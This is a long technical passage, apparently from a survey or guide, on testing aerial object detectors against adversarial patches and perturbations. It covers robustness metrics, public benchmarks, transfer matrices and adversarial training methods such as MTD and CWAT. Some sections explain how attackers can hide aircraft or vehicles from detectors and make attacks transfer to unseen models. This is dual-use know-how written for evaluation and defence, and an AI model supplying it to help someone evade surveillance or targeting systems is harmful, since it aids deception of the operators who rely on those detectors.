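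Dividing AP under attack by clean AP has the same weakness, because it favours detectors with low clean AP. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in aerial images degraded with ordinary noise, blur and weather. RoI Transformer had a higher mean AP50 on the degraded images than Rotated RetinaNet (39.9% against 37.3%) but kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy (52.5% against 54.6%). Someone choosing between two detectors should compare their accuracy under attack. The ratio is more useful for measuring how much of a detector's accuracy an attack destroys.

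AP and confidence can conflict much more sharply. The table shows three detectors from the tests in which Wang and colleagues added the parts of ARMOR one by one. AP ranges from 0 to 1, and each detector's patch comes from an adaptive attack on that detector.

| Training | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch | AP, no patch | AP, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
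| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The same with random patches, then a phase with backgrounds blacked out | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The detector in the middle row has an AP of 0.95 although its mean confidence is only 0.14. This is possible because AP depends on how the boxes rank by score, not on how high the scores are. For example, suppose an image contains four cars that score 0.22, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.07 under attack, and the highest false alarm scores 0.05. The cars' mean confidence is 0.14, but AP is 1 because every car ranks above every false alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the operator would see none of the cars detected.

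The four missed cars matter more to the operator than AP does. Lowering the threshold to 0.06 would recover all four, but the operator does not know an attack is under way and would have to use that threshold on every image. The ranking in those 63 pictures of one street is also weak evidence of how many rocks, sheds and containers would score above 0.06 elsewhere. AP is still worth reporting because it helps diagnose the failure. If AP stays high while confidence collapses, the detector can still tell cars from background, so a better threshold might help, but it won't help if both collapse.

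Whether simulated weather appears to help also depends on the metric. Adding it to the training images raised AP from 0.27 to 0.95 but barely changed the detector's confidence.

In the last row, the disagreement is reversed. Most cars probably stay above the threshold, but Wang and colleagues saw many false alarms, and AP is poor even without a patch. Their complete method adds a final training phase on both ordinary and blacked-out images, which raises AP under attack to 0.97.

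Mean confidence is flawed too, because it hides how much the scores vary. ARMOR's mean of 0.62 has a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 27% of cars would score below 0.5 and go undetected. The most useful figures for an operator are therefore the share of objects missed and the number of false alarms per image, both measured at the threshold the operator uses. The tester has to choose that threshold on clean images and keep it fixed during the attack.

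For defences that work by locating the patch, Zheng and colleagues found that the AP of the attacked object is a much better guide to performance than how well the defence locates the patch.

### Results for each size and class

A single average can hide the failure that matters most to the operator. Under the class attack on COCO, Li and colleagues' most robust Faster R-CNN with a standard ResNet-50 backbone had an overall AP of 14.8%, but its AP was 22.2% for large objects and 5.6% for small ones. So many aerial objects are small by COCO's definition that aerial tests should split the small group further, for example at 16 × 16 pixels.

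Averaging over classes can also hide the damage an attack does. mAP gives equal weight to each of the 15 classes in DOTA-v1.0. If an attack cuts average precision for ships from 80% to zero and doesn't affect the other classes, mAP falls by only 5.3 points, though a port authority would consider the detector useless.

The tester should also count missed objects and false alarms separately. Li and colleagues broke down the errors of three detectors and found that the attacks mostly made them miss objects or report objects where there was only background. The difference matters to an analyst, who might never notice a missed ship but can dismiss a false one.

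### Testing with printed patterns

Physical tests come last because they are slow and hard to repeat. Like the digital tests, they need a random pattern as a control, so the tester photographs the object bare, with a printed random pattern, and with the printed adversarial pattern, all in the same light.

Wang and colleagues tested printed roof patches in the same side street that Du and colleagues had used. On a bare car, the fine-tuned detector's mean confidence was 0.96 and ARMOR's was 0.92. With the printed patch, these fell to 0.38 and 0.75. They also filmed palm-sized model cars to test the effect of motion blur, and ARMOR scored 0.65 without a patch and 0.59 with one. The result supports the digital tests, but the printed patch was computed against the undefended detector, and they did not test a random printed sheet for comparison. The experiment therefore tests ARMOR against an attacker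 who knows nothing about it. A printed patch computed against ARMOR would be a harder test.

### What the public aerial tests measure

Several groups have published tests for aerial detectors, which saves work but can mislead anyone who goes by their names.

Mei and colleagues tested 20 ordinary detectors trained on DOTA against four kinds of patch, placed on or around aircraft. Like Adhikari and colleagues, they treated each detector's output on clean images as the ground truth. This avoids crediting the attacker with aircraft the detector had already missed, but it also hides differences in clean accuracy. They attacked classifiers, but not detectors, with faint changes to the whole image.

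For the physical test, they printed the patches and photographed 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400, which makes a 40-metre airliner 10 centimetres long. With so few aircraft, a detector that finds 9 of the 18 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere between 29% and 71%. They also counted an aircraft as unrecognised only if its confidence fell below 0.2, although they noted that detectors usually run with a threshold of about 0.45. An aircraft that scored 0.3 was therefore counted as recognised, even though a detector in normal use would usually miss it. Comparing raw confidence between detectors is also risky because their scales differ. Without any patch, Cascade R-CNN gave the model aircraft a mean score of 0.999, while ATSS gave them only 0.710.

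DIOR-A and DOTA-A come from Sun and colleagues, who drew 2,000 images each from the DIOR test set and the DOTA-v1.0 validation set to save computation. They measured clean accuracy on these samples and then attacked them, so a new detector needs a freshly computed attack. The "patches" in the paper's title are faint changes, with a budget of 10, to selected parts of each object, unlike printed patches. They alter about 6% of the pixels in DIOR-A and 3% in DOTA-A. The attack still reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on DOTA-A from 68.7% to 26.6%, a fall about as large as on DIOR-A.

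A stronger version of the attack would probably do more damage. Sun and colleagues used ten steps of size 1, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Results on DOTA-A can also mislead, because developers commonly train on DOTA's training and validation images together, as He and colleagues did, and the training data then include every image in DOTA-A.

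He and colleagues measured something else again. To make DOTA-C, they applied 19 common corruptions, such as sensor noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the DOTA-v1.0 test images at five levels of severity. Their main score, mean performance under corruption (mPC), is a plain average:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{19 \times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{19}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{AP}_{50}^{c,s}$$

where c is the type of corruption and s its severity. All 11 detectors lost a lot. The best, ReDet, fell from 76.7% on clean images to an average of 45.9%, with 70.5% for changes in brightness and 18.1% for zoom blur.

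A second set, DOTA-Cloudy, adds clouds copied from ten Landsat 8 images to the same test images. The detectors kept 79% to 86% of their clean AP50, partly because the clouds cover only some of the ground, and results barely changed where the ground was clear.

### Why surviving noise is not surviving an attack

A corruption test averages over changes that somebody fixed beforehand, while an attack searches for the worst change allowed. The gap between the two can be enormous. Suppose the detector's loss responds to small pixel changes in a roughly linear way, with weight $w_i$ for each of n pixel values. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction raises the loss by

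$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical effect is only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^2}$$

In a linear detector with n input values and equally large weights, an attacker's effect is √n times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. For a colour tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, √n is about 1,770. Real detectors aren't linear and their weights are far from equal, but the calculation explains how a detector can be unaffected by visible noise and still fail under a change that nobody can see.

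A detector that ranks well under natural noise can rank lower against adversarial patches. Mei and colleagues tested their detectors against both. YOLOv5 came first for six of the seven kinds of natural noise, which included rain, snow and fog. It ranked second and third against the two attacks with patches on the aircraft, but fell out of the top five for both attacks with patches outside the aircraft. Zhuang and colleagues used computed fog to show the same gap between natural and adversarial robustness in classifiers.

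Corruption tests are still worth running because operators will encounter haze and blur far more often than attacks. They also make a good control. If random noise reduces detection performance as much as the attack does at the same perturbation budget, either the detector is fragile in general or the attack isn't working.

### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

Anyone who has to judge a paper or a supplier's report can ask the following:

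1. What could the attacker change, and by how much? A claim without a budget or a patch size is not comparable with anything.
2. Did the same attack break an undefended detector of the same design? If not, disregard the result for the defended one.
3. Did the testers attack the class loss, the box loss and both, and is the headline figure the lowest of the three?
4. How large was the PGD step, and how many steps were there? Be wary if the step equals the budget, or if all the steps together barely reach it.
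5. Did the attacker know about the defence, and did the testers try more than one adaptive attack?
6. How much clean accuracy did the defence cost? If the answer is almost none, look especially hard at the attack.
7. How many objects did the detector miss, and how many false alarms did it raise, at the threshold that the operator will use?
8. Are there separate results for the operator's own classes and object sizes, and from scenes that played no part in training?
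9. For patches, how did a random pattern of the same size do?
10. Are the code and weights available? Li and colleagues could recheck RobustDet because its developers had released both.

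## Testing whether an attack on one detector works on another

Someone who wants to hide an aircraft usually has no copy of the detector that will search the satellite images, but they can compute a pattern on a detector they do have and hope that it also works on the other one. A transfer test measures how much damage such attacks do. It also checks the white-box test, because an attacker with full access to a detector should be able to do at least as much damage as one without.

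### Why attacks transfer and what stops them

The linear approximation used earlier to compare attacks with noise also gives a rough estimate of how similar two detectors must be for an attack on one to work on the other. The attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that harms the source, the detector used to compute the attack. Each change raises the loss of the target, the detector under attack, if the two detectors agree on the harmful direction for that value, and lowers it if they disagree. If they agree on a share q of the values, and all the weights are equally large, the attack keeps 2q − 1 of its white-box effect. With 52% agreement it keeps only 4%, but on a colour tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that is about 70 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size, so even a slight similarity helps the attacker.

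Detectors resemble each other because developers choose from a few popular backbones, start from weights trained on the same everyday photographs, and often continue training on DOTA. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* found signs of this in adversarial patches. Those computed on four sizes of YOLOv5 had the same style of pattern, while patches computed on YOLO looked completely different from patches computed on Faster R-CNN.

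*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) distinguishes five changes under which an attack may need to keep working: a new image, a different image resolution, different training data, a different backbone and a different detection algorithm. A different algorithm can be especially hard to fool because it may rely on different features. Attackers can improve their chances by computing the attack on several detectors at once.

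Resizing can destroy a faint attack. Suppose the attacker adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, in a checkerboard. If the operator halves the image's width and height by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, the changes cancel out. A coarser pattern, with the same change across each block, would survive. Tiling causes a similar problem, because an aircraft in the middle of the attacker's tile may lie at the edge of the operator's. Attackers can prepare for both by varying the scale and the tile positions while they compute the pattern.

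### How to build and read a transfer matrix

The tester chooses several detectors, computes an attack on each, and runs every attack against every detector. The results form a matrix with one row for each source detector and one column for each target detector, so the white-box results lie on the diagonal. Everything else must stay the same, including the images, the patch size or perturbation budget, and the number of steps. An extra row for a random pattern shows how much damage comes from covering part of the object.

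The choice of detectors also matters, because attacks may appear to transfer more easily than they do if most of the detectors tested are closely related. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) separates transfer among DETR variants from transfer to Faster R-CNN.

The largest published example for aerial detectors comes from AP-PA, the patch attack in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. AP-PA lowers the mean objectness score of all the aircraft that the detector finds, whereas earlier attacks lowered only the highest score. The researchers trained ten detectors on DOTA and computed patches on aircraft images from another dataset, RSOD. They counted each detector's output on clean images as 100% AP. For five of the ten detectors, the results with patches lying on the aircraft look like this, with Swin standing for a detector built on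 a transformer backbone of that name:

| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **6.3%** | 65.8% | 73.1% | 68.9% | 86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 19.4% | **59.2%** | 66.4% | 35.4% | 82.8% |
| YOLOv5s | 9.3% | 65.2% | **63.6%** | 53.7% | 83.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 14.3% | 76.9% | 80.6% | **32.9%** | 80.1% |
| Swin | 66.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% | 29.6% | **73.6%** |
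| Random noise | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 81.4% | 89.1% |

It is best to read the matrix down the columns, because some detectors are fragile whichever patch they face. A useful figure is the share of the white-box damage that a transferred patch achieves:

$$T = \frac{A_{\text{noise}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{noise}} - A_{\text{white-box}}}$$

where each A is the target's AP under that kind of patch. For the Faster R-CNN patch against the Swin detector, T is (89.1 − 80.1) / (89.1 − 73.6), or 58%. In the opposite direction it is 107%. Transfer is therefore not symmetric, and a tester who has measured one direction can't assume the other.

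A value above 100% means that the white-box attack missed a more damaging pattern. This happened in 7 of the 20 columns in AP-PA's two full matrices, one for patches on the aircraft and one for patches beside them. The clearest case is YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5. Its AP was 83.9% with its own patch on the aircraft, but lower with seven of the nine patches from other detectors, and only 75.4% with one of them. A tester should therefore report the lowest AP in each column, even if it lies off the diagonal.

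AP-PA reports falls in AP of up to 87.86 points for white-box attacks and 85.48 for transfer attacks. Both figures are for YOLOv2, the most fragile of the ten detectors, so the small gap between them doesn't show that attacks transfer as well to other detectors. Against the Swin detector, no transferred patch placed on the aircraft lowered AP by more than about 10 points compared with noise.

Results can also depend heavily on the patch's resolution. Most patches were grids of 50 by 50 pixels, scaled to fit each aircraft. Increasing the resolution to 150 by 150 made the YOLOv2 patch much more effective against Faster R-CNN, lowering AP from 68.9% to 14.6%. The same change made the Swin patch less effective, raising AP from 29.6% to 75.0%. The paper accurately describes the effect of resolution as slight in most cases, but these two pairs of detectors are exceptions. Since the matrix gives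 only one patch per source, part of the difference may be due to chance. A tester should compute several patches per source from different random starting patterns.

Patches beside the aircraft seemed to transfer better to the Swin detector, leaving it with 58% to 69% AP, compared with 79% to 86% for transferred patches on the aircraft. The researchers ran no random control for the patches beside the aircraft because these cover none of it. That isn't a safe assumption, since random strips around cars cut mAP by about half in Woo and Lee's tests without touching the cars.

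### Transfer with printed patterns

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, went further and filled the ground around 18 model aircraft with a computed pattern, leaving the aircraft uncovered. They trained four detectors on DOTA and measured the mean confidence that each gave the aircraft:

| Detector | No pattern | Pattern computed on the same detector | Pattern computed on YOLOv5 |
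|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.904 | 0.000 | (the source) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.264 | 0.128 |
| Swin | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.034 |

The transferred pattern worked about as well as the white-box ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have hidden 16 of the 18 model aircraft from Faster R-CNN and all 18 from the other two detectors. The white-box pattern made for Faster R-CNN would have hidden only 14 from it, but a difference of two aircraft means little. The paper slightly understates the transfer because it measures the drops in score from 0.893, 0.967 and 0.914, which are the scores under a rival attack.

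AP-PA did much worse in the same test. Its patches, also computed on YOLOv5, left mean confidence at 0.609 for Faster R-CNN, 0.993 for Swin and 0.921 for FreeAnchor. Area probably explains much of the gap, since Lian and colleagues observe that larger patterns closer to the target are stronger, and their pattern covers the target's whole surroundings. They did not test a random ground pattern of the same size, which might itself confuse detectors that learned to find aircraft on tarmac. For a real 40-metre airliner, the printed surface would have to be wider than the aircraft.

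These results are also not independent. Lian and Mei co-wrote both papers and the 2023 benchmark with model aircraft, and the detectors in all three were trained on DOTA. Shared training data probably makes it easier for an attack to transfer, so an attacker who has to guess what the target was trained on may do worse.

### Transfer to anchor-free detectors

Many older detectors predict boxes by adjusting anchors, which are template boxes of preset sizes. Anchor-free detectors, including recent versions of YOLO, predict each box directly. In *AdvYOLO*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faint whole-image attacks transfer to anchor-free detectors in overhead images. They began with I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random start, using a budget of 20 and taking 25 steps of size 1. Attacks transferred poorly from anchor-based detectors and, more surprisingly, from one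 anchor-free YOLO to another. The white-box attacks removed about 99% of the detectors' clean mAP, but transferred attacks removed less than 25%.

These results make the YOLO detectors look fairly safe from attackers who don't have a copy of the model. Dai and colleagues then designed an attack specifically to transfer between detectors. They built a source network that combines the different convolutional blocks of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, so that the attack would not depend on features specific to one version. They also calculated the box loss over all candidate boxes, including those that NMS would remove, and smoothed the gradient across neighbouring pixels so that the attack would depend less on exact positions.

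With the same budget and number of steps, the new attack removed an average of 67.5% of clean mAP from seven YOLO detectors on NWPU VHR-10, a dataset with ten object classes, and 90.7% on the ship images of HRSC2016. A detector with a clean mAP of 90% would keep an mAP of at least 67% under the plain transferred attack, but only about 29% under an attack that removes 67.5%. The special network isn't necessary, since an attack computed on three ordinary YOLO detectors together came within one percentage point of the new attack, although it took longer.

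The figures depend strongly on the budget, which was 20, or 2.5 times the common choice of 8. On NWPU VHR-10, the average loss rose from 37.8% with a budget of 10 to 82.4% with a budget of 30. All seven targets were YOLO detectors, and the source contained blocks from three of their versions, so the attack might do much less damage to Faster R-CNN or a transformer.

### Transfer between satellites, aircraft and drones

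Published tests of whether attacks transfer between camera platforms seem to be rare. Hartnett and colleagues ran something close to one, using four versions of Faster R-CNN that all started from weights trained on COCO. They left one unchanged and trained the other three further, one each on satellite images with 0.3-metre pixels, aircraft images with 0.15-metre pixels, and pictures from a low-flying drone. They computed patches on each detector, then ran all four detectors on every image that contained a printed patch. But the printed patches failed even against the detectors used to compute them, so the experiment cannot show whether patches transfer.

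The same patches did work in edited images. A patch of 160 by 160 pixels cut the mAP of the detector trained on aircraft images from 0.45 to 0.19, while a random one lowered it only to 0.40. Hartnett and colleagues also pasted a patch computed on satellite images into aircraft and drone images, using the satellite detector throughout. The patch caused false alarms in the aircraft images but did not hide the real cars, though it did hide the vehicle in some of the drone images. Their few examples suggest that changing the imagery can weaken an attack even when the detector stays the same.

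Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main obstacle outdoors. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a 160-pixel patch represents a square 48 metres wide, but they printed it on paper about 1.2 metres wide. In one edited image, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Recomputing one patch while randomly resizing it between half and double its size did not help.

A better test would fix the patch's size in metres and draw it at each sensor's resolution. A 2-metre patch, for example, is about 7 pixels wide in a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels, 13 in an aircraft image with 0.15-metre pixels and 100 in a drone image with 2-centimetre pixels. The tester should first change only the pixel size, by resampling the same images, and then switch to a detector trained on the other sensor's images. If both change at once and the attack fails, the tester cannot tell which change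 stopped it.

### Why keeping the detector secret is not enough

Low transfer does not replace a white-box test. If a supplier reports that patches made using five public detectors barely affect its own, the detector may be robust, or the five may have been poor substitutes. The test can also be misleading if the attack is weak. In Dai and colleagues' results, a better attack raised the damage to the YOLO detectors from under 25% to at least 67.5%. Real attackers may also have more information than the tester assumed. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes some who can observe the target's output scores, and others who train a substitute using the target's predictions and part of its data.

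Transfer rates from different papers are not comparable. Dai and colleagues report the share of mAP lost, while Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes an object's class or lowers the IoU with the original box to below 0.5.

High transfer is more informative, especially from a public base model to the detectors that developers fine-tune from it. Many organisations start from the same downloadable weights. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights but probably keeps many of the features, along with their weaknesses. If so, a single pattern could work against many private detectors the attacker has never seen. There is little direct evidence for this. In the ARMOR study's test of one detector on one street, a patch computed on the original YOLOv3 still lowered a fine-tuned copy's confidence, though less than a patch computed on the copy itself.

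The attacker may also have to do some fine-tuning. Hartnett and colleagues' unmodified COCO detector scored an mAP of 0.00 on overhead images, and an attacker can learn little about hiding cars from a detector that doesn't find them. But each of their detectors took no more than eight hours to train on a graphics card, and the aerial datasets are public.

A defender can fine-tune the detector's public starting weights on public aerial images before an attacker does, and add the resulting model to the transfer matrix as another source. If attacks built using this model do nearly as much damage to the detector as white-box attacks, keeping the detector's own weights secret offers little protection.

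## Adversarial training when a detector has both class and box losses

A detector has separate losses for classes and boxes, so developers who train it adversarially have to choose which errors the training attack should cause. Several groups proposed methods between 2019 and 2022, and each reported an improvement. But when Li and colleagues compared some of these methods under a stronger attack, plain adversarial training did about as well.

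### What the attack tries to raise

For an image with K objects, the training loss of most detectors looks roughly like this:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i,y_i) + w\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_{\text{box}}(\hat{b}_i,b_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_{\text{obj}}(\hat{o}_j,o_j)$$

Here $y_i$ and $b_i$ are the true class and box of object i, $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{b}_i$ are the detector's predictions, and w is the weight on the box loss. The class loss is typically −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gives the true class. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, and it has no upper limit. The box loss grows as the predicted box moves away from the true one. A common version is 1 − IoU plus penalties for the distance between the boxes' centres and the difference in their shapes.

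Only some detectors, such as YOLOv4, have the third term. It compares the objectness score $\hat{o}_j$ of each of the M candidate boxes with the true value $o_j$, which is 1 if the box contains an object and 0 if it doesn't. SSD has no objectness score and treats "background" as one more class, so its class loss also covers the empty boxes.

A developer can do plain adversarial training for a detector by putting this L into Mądry and colleagues' formula and running PGD on it. But a single perturbation then has to work against every object in the image. In a crowded harbour, one pixel can affect the features of several ships, and a change that harms the detection of one ship may help the detection of its neighbour.

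Maximizing the total loss can also favor an attack that hides fewer objects. Lowering one ship's probability from 0.9 to 0.0001 adds 9.1 to the class loss, while lowering ten ships' probabilities from 0.9 to 0.4 adds only 8.1, even though the second attack would hide all ten at a detection threshold of 0.5. A detector trained against the first kind of attack may get little training against the second.

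### How the class and box gradients differ

Zhang and Wang measured how attacks on the two losses interact in an undefended SSD. They selected candidate boxes that overlapped a true object with an IoU above 0.5 and recorded the detector's predictions for them before NMS. Then they ran one-step attacks with a budget of 8. Attacking either loss lowered both the share of correct classes and the average IoU of the boxes, as expected from their shared backbone. In the full detector, NMS also links classification and localisation, because it uses class scores to decide which boxes to keep.

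Next, they compared the two gradients pixel by pixel. The gradients differed in size, and their directions were often inconsistent. They also attacked one image many times from random starting points, raising the class loss in some runs and the box loss in others. They plotted the resulting images on a map that places similar images close together, and the class-loss and box-loss groups overlapped only in part.

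Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, drew the same kind of map for YOLOv4 on a street scene. This time, the class and box attacks did not overlap, while the objectness attacks lay between them and overlapped both. Each map shows attacks on a single image, so it illustrates the conflict but doesn't show how common it is. Choi and Tian also caution that a gap on the map does not rule out a perturbation that raises both losses.

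The difference in size matters because PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient. If the class gradient at a pixel is +0.06 and the box gradient is −0.02, the sum is positive and the attack brightens the pixel, as it would without the box loss. When one loss has the larger gradient almost everywhere, an attack on the total loss is effectively an attack on that loss alone.

### Zhang and Wang's method on one image

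Zhang and Wang's answer was to attack the two losses separately and train on whichever attack does more damage. Later papers call the method MTD, for multi-task domain. For each image in a batch, it works as follows:

1. Add random noise within the perturbation budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the class loss for the noisy image, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises this loss, and cut back any change that exceeds the budget.
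3. Go back to the noisy image and do the same with the box loss.
4. Run the detector on both attacked images and compute the total loss for each.
5. Keep the image with the higher total, discard the other, and adjust the weights to lower the total loss on the one that remains.

Take an invented example, in which only three pixel values matter, the losses respond to them linearly, and the attack starts from the clean image. These are the gradients, that is, how much each loss rises when a pixel value rises by 1:

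| Pixel value | Class gradient | Box gradient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| B | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| C | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

With a budget of 8, the possible attacks have these effects:

| Loss under attack | Change to A, B, C | Class loss | Box loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Class | +8, +8, −8 | 1.84 | 0.54 | 2.38 |
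| Box | −8, +8, +8 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 1.90 |
| Total | +8, +8, +8 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 2.54 |

MTD computes the class attack and the box attack, then trains on the class attack because it gives the higher loss (2.38 versus 1.90). For another image, the box attack might do so.

Ordinary training takes two passes through the network per image, one forward and one backward. MTD takes seven: one forward pass on the noisy image, two backward passes for the two gradients, two forward passes to compare the attacked images, and a forward and a backward pass to train. Reusing the selected image's forward pass can save one of these. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports that Det-AdvProp, which uses the same selection rule, takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. With ten PGD steps per loss instead of one, MTD takes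 44 passes, which is 22 times as many as ordinary training and twice as many as plain adversarial training with ten steps.

### Whether to attack the total loss directly

In the example, the attack on the total loss does more damage than the attack that MTD selects. If the losses respond linearly, no change within the budget raises the total loss more than following its gradient. More generally, MTD searches only among images that maximize one loss or the other, which are a small part of the images the budget allows, so the highest total it can find cannot exceed the highest total overall. If training on the worst case is best, as adversarial training assumes, MTD should be the weaker method.

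It might still work better in practice, for two reasons. Real losses are far from linear over a step of 8, so one step along the combined gradient may miss the worst case. A real attacker can also target one loss instead of the total. In the example, the class attack raises the class loss to 1.84 and the total attack raises it only to 1.52, so training on total attacks doesn't expose the detector to the strongest class attack.

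Zhang and Wang's own results favoured MTD clearly. They trained SSD on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and measured mAP at an IoU of 0.5 with a budget of 8:

| Loss under attack in training | Clean images | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Class | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Box | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| Total | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% |
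| Class or box, whichever is stronger (MTD) | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

Training on attacks against the total loss did worst on clean images and against the class attack. MTD was nearly 11 points better in the hardest test, and within a third of a point of the best score in the easier one. Training against box attacks protected the detector from class attacks better than training against class attacks did, although a defence usually works best against the attack it was trained on. Chance, or a test attack that missed the worst case, may therefore have affected some of the figures.

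Chen, Xie and colleagues tested the selection rule separately in Det-AdvProp, training three sizes of the EfficientDet detector on COCO with a budget of only 1. Keeping the stronger of two attacks gave 0.2 to 0.5 points more mAP on clean images than attacking the total loss, and 0.1 to 0.4 points more on images with noise, blur and simulated weather. The rule seems to help a little, but these tests did not include adversarial attacks.

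### When one object or class dominates the loss

MTD chooses between two losses but ignores how each loss is spread over the objects in the image. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, noticed that attacks on the total loss often left some objects correctly detected. They blamed two kinds of imbalance. A single object's loss can grow without limit and take over the sum, and so can the combined loss of a class that has many objects in the image. Their method, CWAT, deals with both by changing the loss that the attack raises:

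$$L_{\text{CWAT}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\Big[\min(\ell_{\text{cls},j},\beta)+\min(\ell_{\text{box},j},\beta)\Big]$$

C is the number of classes in the image and $n_c$ the number of candidate boxes that match an object of class c. The limit β is 6. Once an object's class loss exceeds 6, which happens when the probability of the true class falls below about 0.25%, its gradient becomes zero. Lowering that probability further no longer helps the attack, so its changes to the image target the other objects instead.

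Averaging within each class first corrects the second imbalance. Suppose an aerial tile shows 90 cars and 2 helicopters, with one candidate box for each. A plain average gives the helicopters 2% of the total weight, so they barely influence the attack and the detector learns little about defending them. CWAT's loss gives them half the weight, so each helicopter counts 45 times as much as a car.

The new loss makes a stronger attack on average. Chen and colleagues attacked a detector they had hardened with CWAT, and its mAP on PASCAL VOC was 22.0% under an MTD-style attack and 19.9% under the class-weighted one. However, cars, one of the common classes, were slightly easier to detect under the class-weighted attack, with an AP of 43.5% against 41.1%, so someone who only wants to hide vehicles would do better with a different attack.

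As a training method, CWAT helped less than the reasoning behind it suggests. Under a ten-step attack on the class loss, it scored 22.4% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 22.1% for the researchers' own version of MTD. The gain was larger on clean images, at 51.3% compared with 46.6%. A simpler variant that limited each object's loss but did not average by class did slightly better than CWAT on both attacked and clean images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes in a typical VOC image, which leaves little for the averaging to balance.

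The averaging mattered more on COCO, whose images contain more classes. Under the class attack on COCO, CWAT scored 14.2%, MTD 13.0% and the simpler variant 10.0%. CWAT did not make the classes equally robust. Under the class-weighted attack on PASCAL VOC, its AP ranged from 43.5% for cars to 3.3% for cows.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the computation needed by using "free" adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training uses each backward pass to get gradients for either the pixels or the weights, while the free method gets both from the same pass. It runs each batch through the network several times in a row, updating both the weights and the perturbation each time. With four runs per batch, it goes through the training set a quarter as many times, so the total computation stays close to that of non-adversarial training.

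The faster training seems to lose almost no accuracy compared with full ten-step PGD training. Li and colleagues tested both on a Faster R-CNN whose backbone had already been adversarially trained. With four runs per batch, the faster method reached an AP50 of 69.7% on clean images and 32.2% under the class attack. PGD training reached 68.9% and 32.4% but took ten times as long. A developer can also use fewer runs to gain accuracy on clean images at the expense of accuracy under attack. With two runs per batch, the detector scored 75.7% on clean images and 25.7% under attack.

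### Objectness in YOLO detectors

MTD and CWAT attack the class and box losses, which can miss the main weakness of a YOLO detector with a separate objectness score. Choi and Tian ran ten-step attacks with a budget of 8 on YOLOv4, using KITTI, a set of street photographs taken from a car. The detector's mAP fell from 80.1% on clean images to 70.5% under the class attack, 69.4% under the box attack and 24.3% under an attack on the objectness loss. Attacking all three losses together reduced it to 24.6%. On traffic scenes from COCO, the class and box attacks each lowered mAP by less than 4 points, while the objectness attack lowered it by 47.

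With only class and box attacks, this detector would seem fairly robust even without a defence. The result is also consistent with patch attacks on aerial detectors, several of which hide aircraft and vehicles by lowering objectness.

Choi and Tian's objectness-aware training extends the MTD procedure to three losses. It computes one attack on each, keeps the one that gives the highest total loss, and trains on that image and the clean one together. They used one-step attacks with a budget of 4 for training and then tested the detectors with ten-step attacks on the objectness loss, also with a budget of 4:

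| Loss under attack in training | mAP on KITTI | mAP on COCO traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 22.2% |
| Total | 39.7% | 34.6% |
| Class or box, whichever is stronger (MTD) | 36.1% | 33.3% |
| Objectness only | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| The strongest of the three | 42.3% | 34.8% |

On KITTI, training against objectness attacks alone was almost 10 points better than training against attacks on the total loss. On the traffic scenes, it was slightly worse, and the full method beat training against the total loss by only 0.2 points. Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box losses conflict more on KITTI, which would make it better to ignore both. The KITTI result could also be due to chance, since the detector had only about 3,700 training images for that dataset. MTD did no better than plain training on either dataset, but it was at a disadvantage because its attacks leave out the objectness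 loss.

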